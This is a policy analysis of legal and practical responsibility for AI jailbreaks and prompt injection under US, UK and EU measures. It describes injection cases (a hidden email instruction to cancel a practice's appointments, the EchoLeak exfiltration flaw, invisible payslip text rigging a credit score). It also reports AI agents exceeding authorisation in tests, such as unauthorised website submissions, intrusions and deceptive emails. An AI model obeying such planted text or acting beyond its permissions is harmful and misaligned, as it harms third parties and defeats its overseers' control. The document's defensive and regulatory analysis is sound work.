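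The Accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If every leading developer has its safeguards audited, a developer that does not will find it harder to claim that it took ordinary care. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

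By December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported after a meeting between the companies and the government, the companies had promised to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The independent committees, which will judge whether the companies are keeping to the Accord, are due to meet by 31 January 2027.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its reporting demands

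On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the head of the government's personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what the government should do.

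Clayton has taken a firmer tone than the Accord. He said in a television interview on 17 October that "the American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He wants companies to report incidents quickly and fully so that the government can help respond, and the Force is considering making this mandatory. The Force also has to examine how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters.

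In the same interview, Clayton said developers are responsible when their AI products hack into government or private websites, even if an AI agent acted independently. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. One of his examples was Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

This failure differs from a jailbreak because no outsider tricked the agents. Anthropic had trained the model, set up the test and run it, so it was developer, deployer and user at once, and there was hardly anyone else to hold responsible. In the example of the jailbroken code checker, responsibility could also fall on the thief who intended the harm, the small firm that let him sign up, and the hospital that may have left a known flaw unrepaired.

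Clayton's remark fits a lorry whose brakes fail much better than one that crashes after its driver disables the speed limiter. People will blame the brake failure on whoever built or maintained the lorry. If the driver disabled the limiter, they will mostly blame the driver, although they may also ask the manufacturer why it was so easy to disable.

His rule is not straightforward even for agents that act without permission. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Nolan reports that the model had internet access because Irregular, the outside firm involved, had misconfigured the test. She also reports that during UK AISI's tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately connected the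 models to the internet and switched off important safety classifiers. It seems unfair to hold only the developer responsible for what its product does after someone else, here a government body, has removed the protections.

A duty to report incidents could also miss many jailbreaks if officials define an incident as something that has caused harm. When a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and tells only the developer, nobody has been harmed yet, but a report would be most useful then because there is still time to fix the problem before a criminal discovers it. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and the Force could ask the same of every developer. It would need to specify how serious a jailbreak has to be. Otherwise, officials could receive thousands of reports about minor problems, such as chatbots that swear, and overlook a jailbreak that could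 help someone attack a power station.

### How large the government's role should be

The government knows things that developers do not. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence, its expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, or its secure computing facilities. The point is correct, though OpenAI may also prefer one federal system to many state laws. For example, the NSA might spy on a foreign intelligence service and learn of a jailbreak that Anthropic's monitoring has missed.

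This helps only if the NSA tells the developer. Intelligence agencies have long faced a similar choice with software flaws, which they can report to the maker to fix or keep for their own spying. An agency that learns of a jailbreak might want to keep watching the people who use it, and warning Anthropic could reveal how the agency found out. Clayton is responsible for the intelligence agencies as well as the Force, so he is well placed to set a rule for when the agencies must warn a developer, though he may also favour secrecy.

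Another reason for a larger public role is independence, since a government tester, unlike a developer, does not lose sales when a release is delayed. Government can also apply one standard to every developer, so that a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. The Accord provides neither independence nor a common standard well, because it covers six companies and lets each choose its own auditor.

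The main argument for a smaller government role is that officials may use their power arbitrarily. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the August framework was becoming a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than the previous administration's rules. The June export controls lend some support to this criticism.

Secret rules can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. OpenAI and Google can send people to a White House briefing and ask what a threshold means. A start-up with 30 employees may learn about it only from the newspapers, and its customers may wonder why the government has reviewed a competitor's model but not the start-up's.

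Reviews also take time. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5, so a full 30-day review before each release would take up about a third of the interval between them. The delay also hurts safety, because defenders have to wait for a model that could help them find flaws in their own systems. That seems acceptable for the few models that could do great harm if somebody jailbroke them, especially if hospitals and utilities get access before the public. But a month's wait would gain almost nothing for a model that adds little to what attackers can already do.

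Much of the objection to a strong government role is about secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned". The test questions would still have to be secret, but the government could publish the threshold at which a model is covered, how well its safeguards must resist attack, how long a developer has to fix a jailbreak, and how the developer can appeal.

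## Products built on another company's model and the UK code of practice

The federal measures of 2026 mostly concern the companies that train models. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also sets expectations for organisations that build those models into products or use them in their own work. These deployers often cannot stop a model from misbehaving, but they decide how much harm it can do.

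### What the deployer controls

Suppose a dental practice answers patients' emails with an assistant that runs on a model rented from a large developer. An email arrives with hidden instructions to cancel all of Monday's appointments, which is a prompt injection. The developer has trained the model to ignore such instructions, but this time the training fails. Even with the same model, the harm depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only draft replies, the receptionist sees an odd draft and deletes it. If it can change the calendar, thirty patients lose their appointments. If it can also open medical records and send emails by itself, a similar message could make it send a patient's records to a stranger.

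The Code tells developers and deployers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The practice could also require its receptionist to approve the assistant's actions, but this works only if she pays attention. If she has to approve 200 actions a day, she will soon click "yes" without reading. If only cancellations and medical records need her approval, she might get five requests a day and think about each one. The Code says organisations relying on human oversight to control a risk must verify the technical measures behind that oversight, so the practice should check that its receptionist would catch a bad request.

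The practice, unlike the developer, also knows who its patients are, so it can let the assistant act only on emails from registered patients, and only on the sender's own appointment. A malicious patient could then do no more than cancel his own appointment. A log of every email and calendar change would let staff find out what went wrong and restore the appointments.

A deployer can also prevent users from talking to the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos 5 runs in the background and customers receive only a fixed kind of output, such as a list of suggested repairs, so they cannot type a request for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, probably rightly, but an attacker could still use a list of repairs to find the flaws. The restriction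 therefore works best when the product checks that customers own the code they submit. Ownership is hard to verify for open-source programs, which anyone can copy.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak. The flaw could have let an outsider extract confidential information without any employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025), and Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May. It became public on 11 June.

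Microsoft classed the flaw as critical, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the scale for software flaws. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack. SecurityWeek noted that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

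The flaw was mainly in the product's design. Willison had seen similar problems in a dozen other products, and he expects them in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Whoever builds the product chooses that combination. A model better at ignoring hidden instructions would make an attack less likely to work, but removing any one of the three would stop this kind of theft altogether.

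Microsoft was clearly responsible for fixing EchoLeak because it had built the product and ran the service. Its customers still controlled a few things, such as which files Copilot could read, but for about four months they made those decisions without knowing about the flaw. Keeping it secret was reasonable because announcing it before a fix existed would have helped attackers.

Responsibility is less clear when the builder and the operator are separate firms. Suppose a start-up builds an email assistant on another company's model, and a law firm runs the assistant on its own computers. A researcher who finds a similar flaw might report it to the model's developer, which could reply that the fault lies in the start-up's software. Once the start-up has written a fix, the law firm has to install it, and may take months to do so. The start-up is responsible for writing the fix and the law firm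 for installing it promptly, and confidential files remain exposed until both have finished.

The Code addresses some of these problems by requiring developers and operators to publish a clear way for outsiders to report flaws. Developers must also supply security updates where possible and tell operators about them. Operators must then pass the updates on to users.

### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection

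Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers will ever solve the underlying problem. David C, its technical director quoted earlier, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the site runs them. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models cannot separate commands from other text in this way, so he concludes that the best anyone can do is make attacks less likely or less damaging.

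He therefore recommends ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do even if an attacker has fooled the model. The dental practice's rule about a sender's own appointment is an example. He is sceptical of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims that it stops prompt injection.

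If he is right, deployers should bear more of the responsibility for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. When someone jailbreaks a model to learn how to attack a power station, the answer itself is dangerous, and a deployer's limits on tools don't make it safer. Preventing such answers depends mostly on the developer's training and classifiers. In a prompt injection, the damage usually comes from the data and tools the model can access, and the deployer chose those.

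### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government consulted on the Code in 2024 and received 123 responses, 80% of which supported its plan. The Code has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal, and lists the roles each one mainly applies to. An organisation can have several roles at once.

| Role | Who it covers | Some of its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts a model or an AI system | Test models and systems before release; supply security updates where possible; tell System Operators about threats it cannot resolve |
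| System Operator | Organisations that deploy a model or system in their own infrastructure, or do so for others under contract | Test the system before deployment; log what the system and its users do; pass on warnings about unresolved threats to End-users |
| Data Custodian | Anyone who controls permission to use data and protects its integrity | Make sure the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data; keep an inventory of assets |
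| End-user | Employees and UK consumers who use the system | Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access |

The duty to warn others about unresolved threats is well suited to prompt injection. A developer that cannot prevent these attacks has to say so, and the System Operator has to tell the product's users. The dental practice would then learn from its supplier that hidden instructions might sometimes work, and could decide not to connect the assistant to medical records.

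A fifth category, "affected entities", covers people and systems that an AI system may affect even if they never use it. In the earlier example of a thief who jailbreaks a code checker to attack a hospital, the hospital would probably be an affected entity. The Code recommends that developers and operators support affected entities after a security incident, but it expects them to agree the details in contracts with End-users. The hospital has no such contract, so it would not know whom to contact for support.

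The firm that sells the code checker would probably count as both a Developer and a System Operator, because it builds and runs an AI system around Fable 5. It would have a developer's duties even though it can't alter the model. A company that sells other people's models without helping to develop or deploy them is probably outside the Code. A cloud host such as AWS might claim this exemption, although running a model in its own data centres looks a lot like deploying it.

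The Code is voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but ignoring even the requirements is not in itself illegal. The Code is about protecting AI systems from attack. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software but never mentions jailbreaks by name, and a firm could follow it closely without considering how its users might harm other people.

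The government always meant the Code to become an international standard. The law firm Hunton explains that the government planned to submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI first produced a technical specification with 13 principles divided into 72 more detailed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. In December 2025, ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a full European Standard. National standards bodies approved it, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

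A European Standard is also voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to it, but buyers can ask for it. A hospital choosing between two code checkers could require the seller to meet the standard, and the seller could require the same of its own suppliers. The Code encourages this by recommending that firms check whether their outside providers follow it. EU law imposes binding duties, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that its nearest equivalents of Developers and System Operators are "providers" and "deployers".

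### Using knowledge of who is asking

A classifier cannot distinguish a security engineer from a thief who sends the same request, so trusted-access programmes check who people are before giving them a model that refuses fewer requests.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended it to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

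In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously relaxed the safeguards on less capable models for approved security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduces three levels of access, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) explains who can get them:

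- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Companies, universities and maintainers of open-source software can apply, as can individuals with a record of reporting flaws.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individuals cannot get it.
- **Specialized Access** is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

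Anthropic tested the first two levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. The ordinary safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. Someone who steals a Red Team account therefore gets more than most jailbreaks would provide. Verification has to continue after approval, and Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

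OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and that the most thoroughly verified users would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two levels, and that the higher one offered a more powerful model.

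The blogger Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the identity checks that American law requires of banks. The comparison is useful because a customer's real name reveals little about where their money comes from, so a bank also has to learn what the customer normally does. Likewise, a verified engineer may have permission to attack one client's network but not another's, and the developer usually has to rely on the engineer's own account of what is permitted.

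These checks also exclude honest people. In an earlier edition of its help page, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's lower level leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. An independent researcher may be as skilled and honest as anyone at a large security firm but have no employer to vouch for her.

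Deployers could help with this because they often know their customers better than the developer does, but developers rely on that knowledge only to a limited extent. OpenAI warns that it may restrict its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is asking and why. Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access through such platforms. The access it grants a company covers that company's own security work, and separate rules apply to products sold to clients. The code checker's maker therefore could not get verified and then give every customer the same freedom. This caution is sensible because one careless deployer could otherwise let thousands of users bypass the checks.

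### How much to expect of deployers

The case for holding deployers responsible is that they make choices nobody else can make for them. The dental practice decides whether its assistant can open medical records, and it benefits from the time the assistant saves. If it bears no responsibility, it has little reason to accept the inconvenience of requiring approvals and limiting the assistant's permissions.

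However, many deployers lack the skill to make these choices well. David C writes that even experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well. A dental practice, which has no web developers, will probably accept the assistant's default settings. The Code requires organisations to train their staff in AI security, but an hour's training will not enable a receptionist to judge how an assistant handles untrusted text.

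Contracts can also give the weaker party more responsibility than it can handle. Anthropic's (2024) terms for companies using its models through Google's cloud required those companies to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their users followed Anthropic's rules. This was fair in one respect, because Anthropic's usage data did not include the content of customers' requests, so the customer was better placed to notice misuse. But a large bank can negotiate such terms, while a firm with five employees usually has to accept them or find another model. Who must compensate an injured third party is a separate legal question.

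Deployers also cannot inspect or retrain the model. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's classifier in June to block the technique in Amazon's report, firms that had built products on Fable 5 could not undo the change, even if their customers' harmless requests started to fail. The Code recommends that developers let operators test such changes in advance. It also requires System Operators to test a system before deploying it, but only recommends that developers share the results of their own tests. A small firm could therefore do all the testing the Code requires without knowing which attacks had already worked on the model. The Code should require developers to share their test results, without the details that would help an attacker.

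The Code also lets System Operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls. This is reasonable if the operator bears the losses. But the dental practice might tolerate a risk that mostly falls on its patients, who never agreed to it and may not know that a model reads their emails.

It would be fair to hold deployers responsible for the permissions they grant, the users they admit and the records they keep, and to hold the developer responsible for the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. The firms that supply AI tools could make the deployer's part much easier. According to David C, SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and better ways of building websites. Owners of small websites did not all have to become security experts. An assistant could likewise come with no access to private records and no power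 to act until the dental practice switched on each permission. The practice would then have a much weaker excuse if it let anyone cancel any appointment by email.

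## Duties set by statute in the European Union and US states

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that regulators can enforce with fines, unlike the British code, which is voluntary. It sets separate duties for the company that trains a model, the firm that builds a product on it, and the organisation that uses the product. California and New York have also passed laws on the most advanced models, but these laws apply only to the models' developers.

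### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act calls a company a "provider" if it puts a model or system on the market, or starts using one, under its own name. Anthropic is the provider of Fable 5, and the small firm from earlier sections is the provider of its code checker. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a finished system in its work.

The strictest duties for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the provider to test such a model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The provider must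 also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The adversarial testing only has to look for systemic risks, so Article 55 covers a jailbreak that helps someone attack a power grid but not one that gets a chatbot to write a pupil's essay.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to inform the firms that build on them. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that an annex to the Act sets out what providers must share. This includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, but not the results of adversarial tests, which go into a separate file for the regulator. As under the UK code, the maker of the code checker may therefore never learn which jailbreaks have worked on Fable 5.

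The Act also regulates "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs or behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions deceptive inputs, which seem to include jailbreaks and prompt injections, though it names neither. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep its logs for at least six months.

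### When a firm takes over a provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. The company that made the assistant must usually help the employer by providing information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

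A different test determines when a firm that modifies a general-purpose *model* becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 calculations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25. By a standard estimate, adapting a model with 100 billion parameters to 10 million tokens (fragments of words) of a firm's own documents takes about 6 × 10^18 calculations, less than a millionth of that threshold.

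This threshold spares small firms from paperwork meant for companies like OpenAI, but it is a poor guide to safety. Retraining can weaken a model's refusals, and the computing power used does not reliably predict how much. A firm could remove most of a model's safeguards while staying far below the threshold. A company that lets customers retrain its model is usually better placed than they are to check the result.

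### What the Code of Practice asks about jailbreaks

Article 55 does not specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks. The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

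The chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example of this. What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model. Mythos 5, for example, which only selected organisations can use, might need less resistance to jailbreaks than Fable 5. The chapter sets no minimum number of hours or attempts that safeguards must withstand, but it says companies will often have to match the state of the art. A company would therefore struggle to show that an advanced model complies if a well-known jailbreak works on it.

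A company deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable must allow for the possibility that someone will get around the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, it must hold back, restrict, or withdraw the model as necessary. The company must therefore itself make the kind of decision that the US government made for Anthropic in June, and explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing that version with the public one shows how much a successful jailbreak would add. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer if publication would materially increase the risk, for example by revealing a working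 jailbreak that helps people make weapons. These protections cover evaluators the company has accepted, so they probably would not help a student who finds a jailbreak on her own or someone who has signed a bounty programme's non-disclosure agreement.

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If an attacker uses a jailbroken model to shut down a hospital's computers, the company may not find out for months, or ever. A later report must explain the cause, including which inputs the attacker used and which safeguards failed.

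These deadlines apply only once a model has contributed to harm. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably not have triggered one, because no attack followed from it. If the finding seriously weakened Anthropic's reasons for thinking the model safe to release, Anthropic might have had to update the risk report that the Code requires companies to give the AI Office.

### A bank's credit-scoring assistant

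Suppose a bank builds an assistant on another company's model to score loan applications. A customer applying for €20,000 uploads payslips containing an invisible instruction to rate him as a low risk, which is a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. The assistant follows the instruction, a loan officer approves the loan, and the customer stops paying after two months.

Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use under the Act. The bank built the system and uses it, so it has the duties of both provider and deployer. As provider, it must make the assistant resist this kind of manipulation, for instance by removing invisible text and checking the stated income against the customer's account. This duty should cover the customer even though Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties" and the bank had invited him to apply, because he had permission to submit documents, not to set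 his own score.

As deployer, the bank must make sure the loan officer understands the assistant well enough to overrule it and has the authority to do so. The bank must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that deployers will have to use for these assessments once it is final.

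The model's developer must give the bank documentation under Article 53, and Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical help the bank needs. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 also applies, but one dishonest loan application is not a systemic risk. The developer could have met every duty even though its model followed the instructions in the hidden text. The Act places no duties on the customer, but he has probably committed fraud under national law.

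If the developer kept quiet about a limitation it should have documented, the bank can complain to the Commission. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), only firms that build on other companies' models can use this channel. The developer and the bank would also have different supervisors. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most systems built on them. For a bank, the national authority will normally be its financial supervisor.

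If the bank had instead bought a finished credit-scoring product, the seller would be the provider and the bank only a deployer, unless the bank rebranded or substantially modified the product.

### Enforcement by December 2026

Most of the bank's duties are not yet in force. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the customer had uploaded his payslips in December 2026, the Act would have required the developer to document its model, but would not yet have required the bank to make its assistant resist manipulation. Banking and data-protection law would still have applied. The delay gives firms more time to prepare, but until it ends the Act puts little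 pressure on the bank, which is best placed to prevent this fraud.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests, order corrections, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

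The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release.

The Office then turned to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission found the documents the companies later volunteered insufficient.

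Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Act does not apply during testing but applies once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute matters less for jailbreaks by customers, which happen on models already on sale.

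On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. As of early December, the AI Office is not known to have fined anyone under these rules or ordered a model off the market, over a jailbreak or anything else.

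An open letter that Uuk describes urges the EU to escalate, if necessary, from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It also says that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. This is a serious weakness in preventing jailbreaks, because a regulator that cannot run its own attacks on a model has to trust the company's account of how well the safeguards work.

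### State laws in America

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have much narrower aims than the EU's Act. They concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, are about the people who check AI systems. The table describes those two in the form proposed in 2025.

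| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires on safeguards | Whether it covers deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report on risks before release; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
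| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| SB 813 | Nobody has to take part; developers of models or applications could seek certification | Meet the standards of a private certifier approved by the state, in return for some protection in lawsuits | Only if they develop an application and seek certification |
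| AB 1405 | Auditors of AI systems | Nothing directly; auditors must enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct | Only as clients of an auditor |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it reduces catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for how hard its model must be to jailbreak. A developer that promises in its plan to withstand a week of expert attack can be penalised for breaking that promise, while one that promises only "reasonable testing" runs little risk of a penalty. Publishing the plans still helps, because customers, journalists and competitors can see which company promised less. New York's legislature originally went further and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law replaced this ban with rules close to California's.

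Neither law would necessarily require a developer to report a dangerous jailbreak before somebody used it. The critical incidents listed in SB 53 are mostly events that have already hurt people, though they also include a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Neither law would have helped the bank, whose loss was far below the catastrophic threshold.

### Federal attempts to override the states

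The White House and many Republicans in Congress want federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. An early attempt failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

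In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to regulate AI lightly. David Sacks, then its AI czar, said 50 different sets of rules would stifle innovation, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, replied that the plan lacked strong accountability for AI companies. Sacks's concern has some basis, since developers already face a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York, and Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. But New York's law borrows so much from California's that one safety plan could probably satisfy both.

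The most detailed proposal came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their draft would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them keep regulating how people use AI. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo audits, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

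The distinction between building and using a model is hard to apply to jailbreak defenses. Training a model to refuse is clearly part of building it, but a classifier runs every time somebody uses the model, and a deployer can add its own filter. If a state required classifiers on models that its hospitals use, the developer would argue that the rule governs building and the state that it governs use, and courts might need most of the three years to decide.

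Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only less strict state laws and let states demand more than the federal minimum. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and state laws remain in force for now.

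### Independent audits

The June draft would require licensed auditors to check each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. This is stronger than the commitments in September's White House Accord, but these auditors too would check only whether a developer follows its own safety plan.

Another problem, which the two California bills address, is that the company being audited usually pays the auditor. SB 813 might make this worse, because developers could choose the most lenient certifier unless the state removed lenient ones. AB 1405 would let people report misconduct by auditors and make it easier to find out who the auditors are. Neither bill would ensure that auditors are good at jailbreaking models, and the few people who are can earn more at the companies they would be auditing.

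Audits also go out of date. One completed on 9 June 2026 would have described a cyber classifier that Anthropic replaced within three weeks. Audits are therefore better for checking things that change slowly, such as whether a company keeps logs, responds to people who report jailbreaks, and tests models before releasing them. Checking whether the safeguards work requires more frequent tests by people trying to break them.

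### The case for statutory duties and the case against

The Fable 5 dispute is the best argument for putting duties in a statute, because the government imposed controls by a letter that did not explain why they were necessary. Under the AI Act, a formal request to a model's provider must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, and set a deadline. Before fining the provider, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. A company that knows these steps in advance can plan for them, and officials who have to give reasons will find it harder to punish a company they dislike.

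Unlike voluntary federal testing, a statute can also bind companies that don't agree to it. Meta did not sign the EU's Code of Practice, but Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that it sells in the EU.

However, a statute gives companies less certainty about jailbreaks than this suggests. The phrase "sufficiently robust" is nearly as vague as the demand to "fix" Fable 5. A company knows how the AI Office will question it, but not how many hours its safeguards must withstand jailbreak attempts.

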